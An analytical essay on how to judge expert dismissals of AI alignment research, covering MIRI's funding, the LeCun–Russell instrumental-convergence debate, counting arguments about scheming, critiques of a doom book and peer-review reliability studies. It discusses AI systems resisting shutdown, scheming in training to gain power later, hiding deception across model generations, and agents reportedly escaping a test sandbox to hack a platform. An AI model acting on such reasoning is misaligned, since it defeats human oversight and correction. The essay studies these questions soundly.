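In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) describes the annual $1.25 million as half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend. The support was conditional on MIRI raising the other half elsewhere.

Open Philanthropy gave two main reasons for the increase. It had made several more grants in AI safety, so it was less worried that a large grant would look like a strong endorsement of MIRI's approach. It had also received a very positive review of logical induction from a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety, had an outstanding reputation in the field, and was highly rated by at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisors. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody with similar qualifications who was as excited about MIRI's technical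 work.

This was the kind of evidence that Dewey had said was missing. It should raise anyone's opinion of logical induction, but not too far. There was only one reviewer, whom Open Philanthropy did not name, so readers cannot check the reviewer's record. A funder that keeps asking good researchers about a piece of work will also tend to find an enthusiast eventually, even if most are unimpressed.

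The new review also did not show that the 2016 reviewers had been wrong. They had read Papers 3 and 4, which MIRI itself did not consider strong results individually. The 2016 process was a poor guide to what would come next because the outside reviewers could not see the result that made those papers worthwhile to MIRI. A funder who looks only at finished papers can easily miss such a result.

Open Philanthropy also judged the quality of the result separately from its usefulness. Most of its advisors' opinions and arguments still left it sceptical of the value of MIRI's research. But it said there was now a much more robust case that the research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". It would not generally have made a comparable grant because of one review, but it already had other reasons for supporting MIRI.

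The change settled a bet from 2016, when a critic who found the first review "fairly damning" wagered $1,000 at even odds with Carl Shulman on whether Open Philanthropy's next review would view the research more favourably. Shulman won and had the money sent to MIRI.

### What became of the programme

Open Philanthropy later gave MIRI more money without announcing a new opinion of its research. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) records a further $2.65 million over two years. A committee set the amount by combining its members' judgements, and Open Philanthropy saw the basic pros and cons much as before. In 2020 it recommended another $7.7 million. The size of the grants is a poor measure of what experts thought of agent foundations, because the published explanations don't describe a large improvement in their opinion to match the increase in funding.

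MIRI itself shifted its priorities away from the programme. Between 2017 and 2020 it concentrated on new research directions that involved much more engineering, and it later made policy and public communication its main focus. The agent foundations team left at the end of June 2024 to continue as independent researchers, according to *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024). Abram Demski wrote more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had eliminated the team as part of its change of strategy. More than a month later, he had not found funding.

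The team left because MIRI thought policy and communication were the most promising way to pursue its mission. That does not mean the 2016 reviewers were right about the mathematics, but it fits somewhat better with their doubts about relevance. MIRI would probably have kept the team if it had still believed that agent foundations was the best way to reduce the risk.

Some people at MIRI still think highly of the work. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), an employee called the team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency in AI. This was a personal opinion of a former part of the employee's own organisation, so it counts for less than an outsider's would. Readers can check the claim about influence by looking at how often researchers unconnected to MIRI use logical induction and what they use it for.

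## Testing a public dismissal for reasons and for boundary-keeping

The people who reviewed MIRI's papers in 2016 had read them and wrote down their reasons. Most dismissals of alignment work reach the public with much less detail, as a remark in an interview or a post on social media. Five questions can help a reader judge how much reasoning is behind such a remark.

### The five questions

- Does the critic state the argument in a form its defenders accept? If not, the objection may be correct about an argument that nobody made.
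- Does the critic name the premise that fails? A reader can ask someone else to check a named premise, which is impossible with a verdict like "science fiction".
- Does the critic hold their own field to the same standard? Someone who objects to speculation in alignment essays but accepts it in machine learning papers is probably reacting to something else. The essays may still be too speculative.
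- Does the critic gain from the exclusion? The gain can be money, standing, lighter regulation or funding for a rival approach.
- Does the critic say what would change their mind? A critic who does has given the reader something to watch for. If no observation could count against the verdict, it probably doesn't depend on evidence.

A poor motive, such as boundary-keeping, reduces the value of a verdict given without reasons, because the critic might have given the same verdict whether or not the argument was sound. It does not weaken a reason that other people can check. If a locksmith says that a competitor's lock opens with a hairpin because he wants to sell his own locks, anyone with a hairpin can still test the claim.

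### Andrew Ng and overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng taught AI at Stanford, built AI systems at Google and in 2015 was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. The best-known version of his remark, which Fortune (2016) reported from a conference, is "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars."

Ng had given a longer version a year earlier, in an interview that Robohub's *The case against killer robots* (2015) dates to 27 February. In the full text, which Splinter published under the same title, he conceded that some AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years. He said overpopulation on Mars might also become a serious problem one day, but he thought it was "just not productive to work on that right now".

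The longer version has two premises: dangerous AI is very far off, and nobody can do useful work on such a distant problem. Ng supported the first by saying that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms, since translation systems had read far more text than any person could in a lifetime and still translated much worse than people. The second premise needs separate support, because if a problem is 40 years away and takes 30 years to solve, work on it has to start within ten years. When the interviewer asked about AI 40 years ahead, Ng talked about algorithms and did not answer directly.

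Ng named his premises, but he did not state the argument as its defenders do. He spoke of software turning evil and of sentience. Instrumental convergence requires neither, so quoting him against that thesis does not address it.

Baidu had an interest in keeping the public relaxed about AI. But Ng, its chief scientist, went against that interest in the same interview by warning that AI could displace workers much faster than industrialisation had. He also told the 2016 conference that he didn't object to other people forming committees on the risk, as long as he didn't have to join, so he was describing his own priorities and not excluding anyone.

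He never said outright what would change his mind, but his reason implies that progress in AI could. If his case depends on AI being far from human ability, it weakens as AI gets closer. People who now quote the remark as an expert's opinion of today's systems leave out when he made it.

### The 2019 exchange on instrumental convergence

In 2019 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued in a *Scientific American* opinion piece, "Don't Fear the Terminator", that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. When LeCun posted it on Facebook, Elliot Olds commented that he had never seen LeCun directly address the claim that power and survival are useful for almost any goal. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange that followed.

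Stuart Russell began with a toy Markov decision process in which a robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human may switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell said the robot would necessarily press the button.

Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the human has probability p of switching off the robot before it gets the coffee. The expected value is 1 − p if the robot leaves the human alone and 1 if it presses the button. If pressing carries no penalty, it is the better choice for any p above zero, even for a robot with no hatred or survival instinct.

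LeCun restated the argument in nearly Russell's own words, that a robot can't fetch coffee if it is dead, and gave five replies:

1. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no more reason to preserve itself.
2. Only very stupid designers would give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms.
3. Only incompetent ones would leave themselves no way to add terms later.
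4. Any machine is physically vulnerable, as people are to viruses far less intelligent than they are.
5. A machine built only to neutralise a rogue one would always win with similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones.

The replies about safeguard terms identify the premise LeCun rejects, that the robot cares only about coffee. Suppose the designers subtract a penalty c for pressing the button. Pressing then has an expected value of 1 − c and not pressing has 1 − p, so the robot leaves the human alone whenever c is larger than p. With p at 5% and c at 0.5, pressing is worth 0.5 and not pressing is worth 0.95, so the robot doesn't press, and LeCun is right that one extra term repairs the example.

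Richard Mallah, another participant, answered that there are too many caveats to write each one into the objective. In the example, if the robot can also lock the human out of the room and nobody thought to penalise that, locking the door earns the full 1 again. The disagreement is about whether designers can write or train in enough terms to cover the actions a very capable system might find.

Zador objected that attacking people is risky because they retaliate. If pressing the button carries a probability r of losing the coffee anyway, the robot presses it only when r is smaller than p. Russell replied sarcastically that 2 + 2 apparently no longer equals 4, because one of the 2s might have been a 3. Zador instead compared the killer robot to picking 642 and −638 when asked for two numbers that add up to 4. He said the robot was a solution, but not a natural or likely one.

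Russell and Zador both had a point. Russell had shown that the behaviour can follow from a harmless goal, and Zador was asking how often it would. In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, Alex Turner, who was then working on the power-seeking theorems, complained that nobody in the exchange realised they should be debating how likely the behaviour was. He thought the exchange might disorient a newcomer.

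Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, asked why anyone would build machines that don't share human values. Russell said people do it all the time, for example when social media companies select content to maximise clicks. LeCun answered that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell took this as proof of his case, since Facebook must originally have had the wrong objective. LeCun found the story unremarkable, because people had noticed bad side effects and corrected them.

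They drew opposite conclusions from the same fact because they disagreed about whether people will still be able to make corrections when the system is much more capable. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, identified this disagreement when he wrote that as agents become more powerful, each mistake does more harm and leaves less time to react.

Bengio also made the most technical objection, which LeCun could not attribute to ignorance of machine learning. LeCun had suggested that powerful AI systems could set the objectives of other AI systems, rather like the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, where one network produces images and the discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. Bengio pointed out that such judging networks tend to be biased, and that a generator trained against a fixed discriminator collapses to a single kind of output.

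By the end LeCun had listed what he thought they might agree on: nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update objectives and must do so when bad effects emerge, and training a machine's objectives should be easy. He said they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a system with a bad objective that nobody can modify and enough power to threaten humanity. This dismissal is much narrower and more useful than "Don't Fear the Terminator".

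Neither side applied one standard consistently. LeCun gave no evidence that specialised machines always win. Russell had told *Vanity Fair* that it was "simply and mathematically false" to say that machines would have no reason to preserve themselves. He extended the point to any goal, which a toy example cannot establish. Both also had something to gain. LeCun worked for the company whose objective Russell was criticising, and Russell was recommending his own approach, in which machines stay uncertain about what people want.

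LeCun gave a condition for taking the subject more seriously. He said that until somebody had "some visible path towards autonomous AI systems with non-trivial intelligence", they were arguing about the sex of angels, and that essentially no AI system of the time was autonomous. Both statements are specific enough to check against later systems.

Bengio suspected that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% probability of solving the problem and that Russell would not. If the remaining 0.1% means the death of eight billion people, the expected loss is eight million lives. Expertise in machine learning may help someone estimate the probability, but deciding what probability is acceptable is not a technical question.

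### Belrose and Pope on counting arguments

A scheming AI behaves well in training in order to gain power later and pursue other goals. Joe Carlsmith's report on scheming discusses a counting argument for expecting such systems. The argument is that a non-schemer needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, since good behaviour in training serves all of them. There are therefore "more" possible schemers, and training will probably produce one unless something favours non-schemers.

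Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, quoted Carlsmith's statement of this argument and then built a parallel one about memorisation. A network that generalises has to compute something fairly specific on new examples, whereas a network that has only memorised its training examples can do anything on new ones. By this reasoning, there are "more" memorising networks, so training should nearly always produce one.

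Their example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 sums. With 10,000 possible values for each number, there are 100 million possible pairs, and the answers run from 0 to 19,998. The number of functions that fit all the training examples is

19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) ≈ 2.75 × 10^430,096,561.

A function drawn at random from this set would get each unseen sum right with probability 1/19,999, or about 0.005%. But actual networks learn to add numbers they have not seen. Larger networks, which can represent even more bad functions, usually generalise better than smaller ones.

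Belrose and Pope used an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues to rule out the possibility that networks can't represent the bad functions. Goldstein's team deliberately trained networks to do well on the training examples and badly on others. They found such networks easily, often close to the good ones. Ordinary training still avoids them, so it is nothing like a random draw.

According to Belrose and Pope, the underlying mistake is the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. The result depends on how one divides up the possibilities. For example, any event gets a probability of 50% if the only two possibilities are that it happens or it doesn't.

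This objection does well on the five questions. Belrose and Pope quote the argument, name the inference that fails, and support the objection with results that any machine learning researcher can check. The objection depends on their knowledge of how networks generalise, and a philosopher without that knowledge might have missed it. Machine learning researchers have made the same mistake themselves. A well-known 2006 textbook used the same sort of reasoning to warn against models with more parameters than data.

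Several replies were good too, including Carlsmith's. He welcomed the criticism and conceded that his preferred version, which he calls hazy, was not very rigorous, but he denied that the success of generalisation is much evidence about scheming. Suppose Bob went to a restaurant in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. Chinese is a sensible guess. Learning that Bob played golf last week, even though the city has far more cinemas than golf courses, should hardly change that guess. To change it, we would need to know what Bob likes. Similarly, Carlsmith wanted Belrose and Pope to identify the property that training favours and show that schemers lack it. A schemer does generalise, in that it pursues the same goal in training and afterwards.

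Others replied that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. Training picks settings of a network's parameters, and a simple function corresponds to many more settings than a complicated one. If programs are ten bits long, a function that needs only three bits leaves seven free, so 2^7 = 128 programs compute it, while only two programs compute a function that needs nine bits. Counting programs therefore favours simple functions and predicts that networks generalise. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, was among those who defended a corrected argument of this kind in the discussion under the essay.

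The correction keeps the method valid but weakens the original conclusion, since someone now has to show that schemers are simple in the relevant sense. One participant also cited an experiment in which the coin in a game was always at the right-hand edge of the training levels, and the agent learned to run to that edge instead of collecting the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training levels fixed this, although countless strange rules would also have fitted the new levels. Someone else answered that the coin agent is a poor model for the worry about schemers, because a system that understands its training could give the right answers whatever its goal, so better examples would not help distinguish the goals.

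Belrose and Pope's main argument, which is about generalisation, is not enough to justify their estimate that the probability of spontaneous scheming is perhaps 0.1% or less. Refuting an argument for scheming removes a reason to expect it, but an estimate that low also needs positive evidence that training disfavours schemers. They discussed such evidence only briefly and promised to say more later. For instance, they mentioned that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply when it notices a chance to escape.

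The dispute was still going in May 2026, when *Counting arguments in AI safety* approached it through Bertrand's paradox. The probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4, depending on whether one picks random endpoints, a random point along a radius or a random midpoint. "Random" has no definite meaning here until someone specifies how to draw the chord, and the same is true of a "random" goal.

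A critic replied that friendly goals occupy a tiny part of the space under almost any reasonable way of dividing it. The post's author answered with an analogy from biology. Very few of the possible genomes for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse produce legs, yet evolution produces legs repeatedly. Nobody knows how hard it is to set up a training process that reliably produces "don't kill us" in the same way. The author concluded that counting arguments provide some evidence, which weakens the further they are from how training works. This verdict is more moderate and better supported than Belrose and Pope's "no evidence".

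### Machine learning researchers on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI systems trained by anything like current methods will end up with preferences very different from what their developers intended. They also argue that once such systems are powerful enough, everyone will die as a side effect.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) is one of the most detailed hostile responses. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, and they disclose their stake in the opening line, where they write that their critics say their work will destroy the world.

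Barnett and colleagues quote the central claim of Yudkowsky and Soares's book at length, so a reader can compare it with their objections. One objection is to the book's analogy with evolution, which says that nobody could have predicted from natural selection that humans would like ice cream, and that training is similarly unpredictable. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution adjusts only the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life, while gradient descent adjusts every parameter of the network directly. They find gradient descent closer to human learning, where some results are predictable. For example, a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

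This objection identifies a premise and depends on knowledge of training, but it isn't decisive. One reader pointed out that developers choose a measure of error and a rule for updating the network, both simple enough to fit into a genome, and leave training to set the individual parameters. So although developers can reach every parameter, they may have much less precise control over the result than that suggests.

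Barnett and colleagues also discuss six kinds of bad behaviour that Yudkowsky and Soares list as signs of alien drives, such as blackmail in tests, cheating on coding tasks and flattery. They say all six are distinctly human. That is a fair objection to the word "alien", but it is less reassuring about safety, because a very powerful system with ordinary human vices could also be dangerous.

The critics do less well at applying equal standards. They complain that the book relies on parables and analogies, but they use analogies to Microsoft and to genetically enhanced humans to support their own forecast that people will be able to fix problems step by step. They do have some direct evidence, since language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. But Yudkowsky and Soares dispute that this will continue with systems able to resist correction.

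They call the book's method closer to theology than to science because it concerns ultrapowerful beings that nobody can observe and ends in salvation or doom. On its own, this comparison would be pure boundary-keeping, but it follows several pages of specific objections, which a reader can still consider while ignoring the label.

An alignment researcher raised a different doubt in the discussion of *A non review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers get only one try, because they can safely test a system only before it can take over, and their methods must still work afterwards. Their online supplement compares this to making a colleague, Bob, mock dictator of a town to see whether he can be trusted with a country. The researcher answered that there will be many Bobs, because each generation of models will do bigger jobs than the last, and that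 a tendency to deceive would show up in increasingly large failures well before any model could take over.

Suppose scheming models had an independent 30% chance of giving themselves away in each of ten generations. All ten would stay hidden with probability 0.7^10, or about 3%, so ten clean generations would be good evidence that the models were not scheming. But if models give themselves away only while they are too weak to avoid it, the later generations add very little evidence. The researcher acknowledged that people can also see failures and explain them away, and other participants thought this was already happening.

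The researcher said it would count against his view if superintelligence could not come from scaling up current systems, because lessons from those systems might then not carry over. In that case, though, he would also expect superintelligence to take longer. He asked what evidence from current AI would change the other side's view. One participant replied that he would like to see almost no failures in safety tests within the models' abilities, or a full explanation of how GPT-2 Small, a tiny language model from 2019, works. He then admitted that even this probably wouldn't change his overall opinion, which makes his answer to the fifth question weak, though more honest than most.

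### LeCun and others in the autumn of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun said such incidents were totally preventable. He said the agents had done exactly what people asked of them, but the sandboxes, isolated environments for running software safely, "were leaky and horribly designed".

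Security specialists can check that claim, and it may well be right, but it doesn't contradict the alignment argument. Russell's robot also does exactly what people asked of it, which was his point. LeCun's explanation is also hard to reconcile with what he said in 2019, when he asked why anyone would be so stupid as to build a car without brakes. He now says that many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity, which suggests they may not prevent failures that are preventable.

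In Seoul on 12 October, LeCun gave another reason. According to Park (2026), in a Korean report for iNews24, he said that AI improves gradually across many areas, so a system with superhuman powers cannot suddenly appear and rule humanity. He thought that with proper safety standards, developing AI would be safer than building jet aircraft. His argument also rests on a real premise, and the researcher who wrote about the many Bobs relies on a similar one.

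Much of the rest of the Fortune interview was about people. LeCun called effective altruism, a movement with many members who worry about AI risk, "super toxic", and he called Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, "completely deluded". These remarks could be removed without losing any evidence or argument about whether AI is dangerous.

LeCun has a stake of his own. His company, AMI Labs, builds world models, systems meant to learn how the physical world behaves, and Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he considers large language models a dead end. Constantin (2026), in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*, reports that he was raising $1 billion for this approach while criticising rival labs. But he held much the same opinion about AI takeover in 2019, long before he founded the company, so the company can't be the source of that opinion. The executives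 he criticises also have a stake, because they sell language models.

Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning at Berkeley who now works in Paris, was harsher. In an interview with Cerf (2026), published as *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, he said that "none of the steps" in Geoffrey Hinton's argument about superintelligence "is credible". As Jordan summarised it, Hinton, a founder of deep learning, argues that we have worked out how the brain operates, that we can reproduce it in silicon and copy it many times, and that combining what the copies learn will lead to explosive growth and superintelligence.

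Rejecting every step without giving reasons leaves a reader little to check. One step also looks credible, because identical copies of a network can learn from different data and combine what they learned. Companies routinely train large models this way across many chips. Jordan may have meant that this doesn't lead to superintelligence, which would be a reasonable objection, but to a different step.

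He also said that many of the worried young employees at AI companies aren't really engineers, and that resigning in protest lets them feel virtuous after they have secured their stock options. This is a judgement about people, though an engineering background does matter for some claims. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of language models, handled the question of background better when he responded to Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic and had said publicly that AI might kill everyone by the end of the decade. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) rejected the forecast but defended Coxon against false stories about his career. Marcus thought Coxon was well placed to report what people at the two companies believe, but that other things Coxon said were outside his expertise.

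### Machine learning and alchemy

Machine learning researchers' response to someone questioning the rigour of their own field is a good test of whether they apply equal standards. In December 2017, Ali Rahimi of Google accepted the Test of Time Award at NIPS (now NeurIPS). In his speech, he said that machine learning had become alchemy because researchers had methods that worked but often could not explain why.

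In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun called the comparison insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He argued that working devices have nearly always come before the theory, as the telescope came before optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. He thought Rahimi's attitude was dangerous because it had already led researchers to abandon neural networks for more than ten years. The networks worked well, but nobody could prove that training them would succeed. He compared choosing methods for their theory to looking for lost keys under the street light.

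Rahimi, in *Response to Yann LeCun*, said that theory was not the problem and that he wanted simple experiments and simple theorems, so that newcomers could understand what experts had learned. Rahimi and Recht (2017), in *An Addendum to Alchemy*, said that by rigour they mostly meant better experiments. They objected to researchers who only try to beat benchmarks, and wanted controlled tests of why a method works. *Alchemy, Rigour and Engineering* (2017), a blog post sympathetic to both men, concluded that LeCun had argued against points Rahimi didn't make.

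LeCun, at the centre of machine learning, failed the first question when the critic was a colleague whose talk he had just heard, so misreading a critic doesn't require hostility to outsiders. It also helped that Rahimi and Recht were easy to correct. One of their examples of unstable training turned out to be a software bug that rounded a setting from 0.999 to 1 and caused divisions by zero. They said so in public and kept the examples that held up. *Google AI Expert* reports that Rahimi and colleagues proposed specific remedies in a 2018 follow-up, such as removing parts of an algorithm one at a time to see which ones matter.

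Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt made a wider complaint in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018). Steinhardt had been one of Open Philanthropy's four advisors on MIRI. They described four habits: presenting speculation as explanation, failing to identify what caused an improvement, using mathematics to impress instead of to clarify, and using words with misleading everyday meanings. An example of the second habit would be a paper that credits a new design for a gain that came from more careful tuning.

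Critics fault alignment essays for speculation and loaded terms, almost the same complaints that Lipton and Steinhardt made about machine learning papers. A machine learning researcher who rejects an essay on those grounds should be willing to reject conference papers on them too. But a bad explanation does more damage to an alignment essay, because the essay often contains nothing else of use, while a machine learning paper may still contain a working method that other people can run.

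Both alignment theorists and their critics can use LeCun's reply to Rahimi. He showed that a field can discard good work by insisting on one kind of evidence, and theorists can say that machine learning is now doing this to them. But neural networks had experimental results supporting them when researchers abandoned them, and agent foundations has nothing comparable. The history he cites also suggests that theorists who want to understand advanced AI before anyone builds it are attempting something unusual. They would answer that steam boilers often exploded before engineers understood them, and that society could survive those explosions but might not survive a comparable failure of advanced AI.

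### When it is fair to demand experiments

The best argument for demanding experiments comes from deep learning. Able people with good mathematics expected very large networks to memorise their data and fail on anything new. Their reasoning was plausible and appeared in textbooks, but it was wrong, and training the networks revealed this faster than discussion could have. If intuition failed on systems that people could already build, it deserves less trust on systems they can't.

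Experiments also let people settle a dispute without trusting each other. People who know the subject well have argued about counting for more than two years, whereas moving the coin in a few game levels immediately answered a narrower question. And busy researchers need some way to choose what to read. *Why don't most AI researcher engage with Less Wrong?*, a post on the forum where much alignment theory appears, reports what its author heard from people in machine learning. Many thought Yudkowsky's approach was "not rigorous enough to even disprove" because they couldn't see how it would work in mathematics or code. The author thought they were missing important warnings but considered their standards reasonable.

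The argument against making experiments the only standard is that some claims are about conditions nobody can safely create. If the worry is that a system will behave well until it can win, both the worried and the unworried expect good behaviour beforehand, so observing it can't show who is right. Bob's term as mock dictator has this problem because he knows the townspeople can still remove him. Researchers can try to make a model believe it has a real opportunity, but they need a theory to judge whether it was fooled.

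A strict rule requiring experimental evidence would also exclude the critics' claims. LeCun had run no experiment showing that a specialised machine defeats a rogue superintelligence, and Barnett and colleagues had none showing that gradual correction will keep working. Their reassuring forecasts also concerned systems not yet built. Someone who says "there is no evidence, so there is no danger" is demanding evidence of danger but not of safety.

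Barnett and colleagues suggest a fairer request, that a theory of how training shapes AI systems make some testable predictions about the systems that come before superintelligence. They agree that asking for evidence from an unfriendly superintelligence would be unreasonable. Theorists can make such predictions for most of their claims about training, and they should say in advance which results would count against their theories. They may have none for the claim that behaviour will change once an AI is able to take over. A critic can then fairly hold that claim with less confidence, but can't treat the missing experiment as a refutation.

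## Checking the record of the judges

A judge can study a piece of work, give technical reasons for a verdict and still be wrong, so the weight a verdict deserves depends partly on how often similar verdicts have been right. Some of the best data come from machine learning itself, because NeurIPS organisers have twice sent the same papers to two separate committees.

### Two committees for the same paper

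In 2014 the conference's programme chairs, Cortes and Lawrence, picked about 10% of the 1,678 submissions at random and sent each to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports what happened to the 166 papers that went through the whole process.

| | Committee 1 accepts | Committee 1 rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepts | 22 | 22 |
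| Committee 2 rejects | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 25.9%. Each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger repeat by the chairs of the 2021 conference. They duplicated 10% of the submissions without telling the reviewers, and analysed 882 papers. The two committees disagreed on 203 of them, or 23.0%, and again each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. If both had accepted papers at random at the same rate of 22.7%, they would have disagreed on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1%, so the real reviewing was better than chance, but not by a wide margin.

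Many of these papers could have been either accepted or rejected. When the organisers asked the senior reviewers in charge of the disputed papers to explain the disagreements, they called the paper borderline in 48% of their answers, stood by their own committee in 45%, and thought the other committee had been right in only 7%. But sometimes one committee had found an incorrect proof, or very similar earlier work, that the other had missed. On 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite conclusions even though each was unanimous.

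The 2021 figures show that one committee's rejection is weak evidence of how another would decide. A randomly chosen committee had about a 23% chance of accepting a given paper. The chance was 14.9% if another committee had rejected the paper and 49.4% if another had accepted it. A rejection was therefore 1.7 times as likely for a paper that the second committee would also reject (85.1%) as for one it would accept (50.6%). So if a funder thinks a panel of this kind has an even chance of backing a piece of work, learning that one such panel rejected it should lower the estimate to about 37%.

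Much of the disagreement comes from differences of opinion. Cortes and Lawrence split each score into the quality that all reviewers see, the reviewer's general harshness, and the reviewer's own opinion of that paper. After they removed harshness, shared quality and personal opinion each explained about half the variation.

Cortes and Lawrence also checked how often other researchers had cited the papers seven years later. Among accepted papers, scores had no significant correlation with citations. Among the rejected papers they could trace, there was a weak correlation (0.22). One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. Citations measure influence more than truth, and accepted papers all have fairly high scores, which makes a correlation harder to find.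 Still, the result is a reason to trust reviewers more when they say a paper has a serious flaw than when they say it will not matter.

In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026), an independent researcher, describes the 2014 and 2021 experiments as still the only direct measurements. Huang estimated the same disagreement rate from public reviews of 36,113 papers submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2025. The method separates what a paper's reviewers agree on from their individual differences, then simulates a second committee. The estimated rate is 20% to 25%, with no clear trend.

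That is probably too low. ICLR reviewers see each other's comments before they finalize their scores, and Huang's model treats agreement that comes from discussion as if it came from the paper's quality. With four reviewers per committee, the model predicted 21.9% disagreement. The comparable figure from the 2021 experiment, excluding withdrawn papers, was 26.6%.

*APRES* (2026) reports a test, modeled on the NeurIPS experiments, in which committees of language models agreed more often than human committees. But committees can agree without being accurate. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree perfectly by accepting the papers with the most references. Models trained on similar text may share mistakes, and so may professors who learned their standards at the same conferences.

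None of these studies looked at alignment theory. Reviewers who know a subject less well might disagree more, because they are guessing, or less, because the same unfamiliar features put all of them off. Either way, one reviewer's rejection is not conclusive, since the NeurIPS figures show that even specialists judging ordinary papers in their own field often reach opposite decisions.

### How distance from the subject changes a verdict

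Two studies of medical research found that closeness to a subject pushes verdicts in a particular direction, though the direction differed between the studies. A funder therefore can't rely on asking many outsiders and letting their errors cancel out, as it could if outsiders were only less accurate than insiders.

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, changed how an American medical school awarded grants for research on endocrine disease. They recruited 142 researchers from inside and outside that specialty and randomly assigned each 15 of the 150 proposals, which made 2,130 pairings of reviewer and proposal. Reviewers did not know who had written a proposal, who else was reviewing it or what the other reviewers thought.

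Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals that were closer to their own expertise. The closest pairings scored 1.1 points lower than the most distant ones on a ten-point scale. Because the pairings were random, the quality of the proposals can't explain this. Boudreau and colleagues think that specialists notice more in a proposal, and that what they notice beyond the obvious is mostly problems, because a proposal's promise is easy to see but it takes experience to see why it will fail in the laboratory. In a talk on research funding, Gallo (2016) also reported that reviewers with more expertise tended to score more harshly, though seniority mattered too.

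Boudreau and colleagues also found that proposals with a little novelty scored better, and only highly novel ones scored worse. This result is less certain because nobody can randomly assign novelty to a proposal. Reviewers may have misunderstood ideas outside the established approach, but the study could not rule out that very novel proposals are worse on average.

In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2017) studied committees at the US National Institutes of Health and found that reviewers favoured work in their own area but were also better at telling which of it was good. The benefit of their knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from their bias.

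*Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013), an earlier draft, explains how Li separated expertise from bias. She had records of almost 100,000 applications and counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Good scientists get more citations, so a simple comparison would have confused closeness with quality. Li therefore compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of committee members, but by different numbers of permanent members, who have more influence than temporary ones. She measured quality by later citations of the research each application proposed. She could do this even for rejected applications, because scientists often apply with work that is nearly finished.

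Li found that closeness brought some bias, which helps weak and strong applications alike, and some knowledge, which helps strong applications and hurts weak ones. In the draft, one more close permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, about as much as a quarter of a standard deviation increase in quality would. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) reports her estimate that excluding close reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by about 3%.

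So close reviewers were harsher in Boudreau's study and more generous in Li's. One possible reason is that Boudreau's reviewers scored anonymous proposals alone, while Li's NIH reviewers knew whose work they were discussing and could argue for their own area in front of a committee. The studies also measured closeness differently, Boudreau's by overlap in knowledge and Li's by whether the reviewer already valued the applicant's work enough to cite it.

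Both studies compare medical researchers with other medical researchers, who agree on what an experiment is. The gap between deep learning and agent foundations is larger and of a different kind. Li's measure of quality would also work badly in agent foundations, where a few dozen theorists who cite one another could make weak work look influential. Boudreau and colleagues had no measure of true quality, so their data can't show directly whether the generous outsiders or the harsh specialists judged more accurately.

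With those limits, the studies suggest that distance alone does not make people harsh. When a machine learning researcher dismisses an alignment paper, any bias is therefore more likely to come from the work's novelty than from unfamiliarity with its details. When an alignment theorist praises a colleague's paper under their own name, the situation resembles Li's committees. The praise probably contains both real information and some favouritism, so ignoring it would lose useful information.

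### The perceptrons controversy

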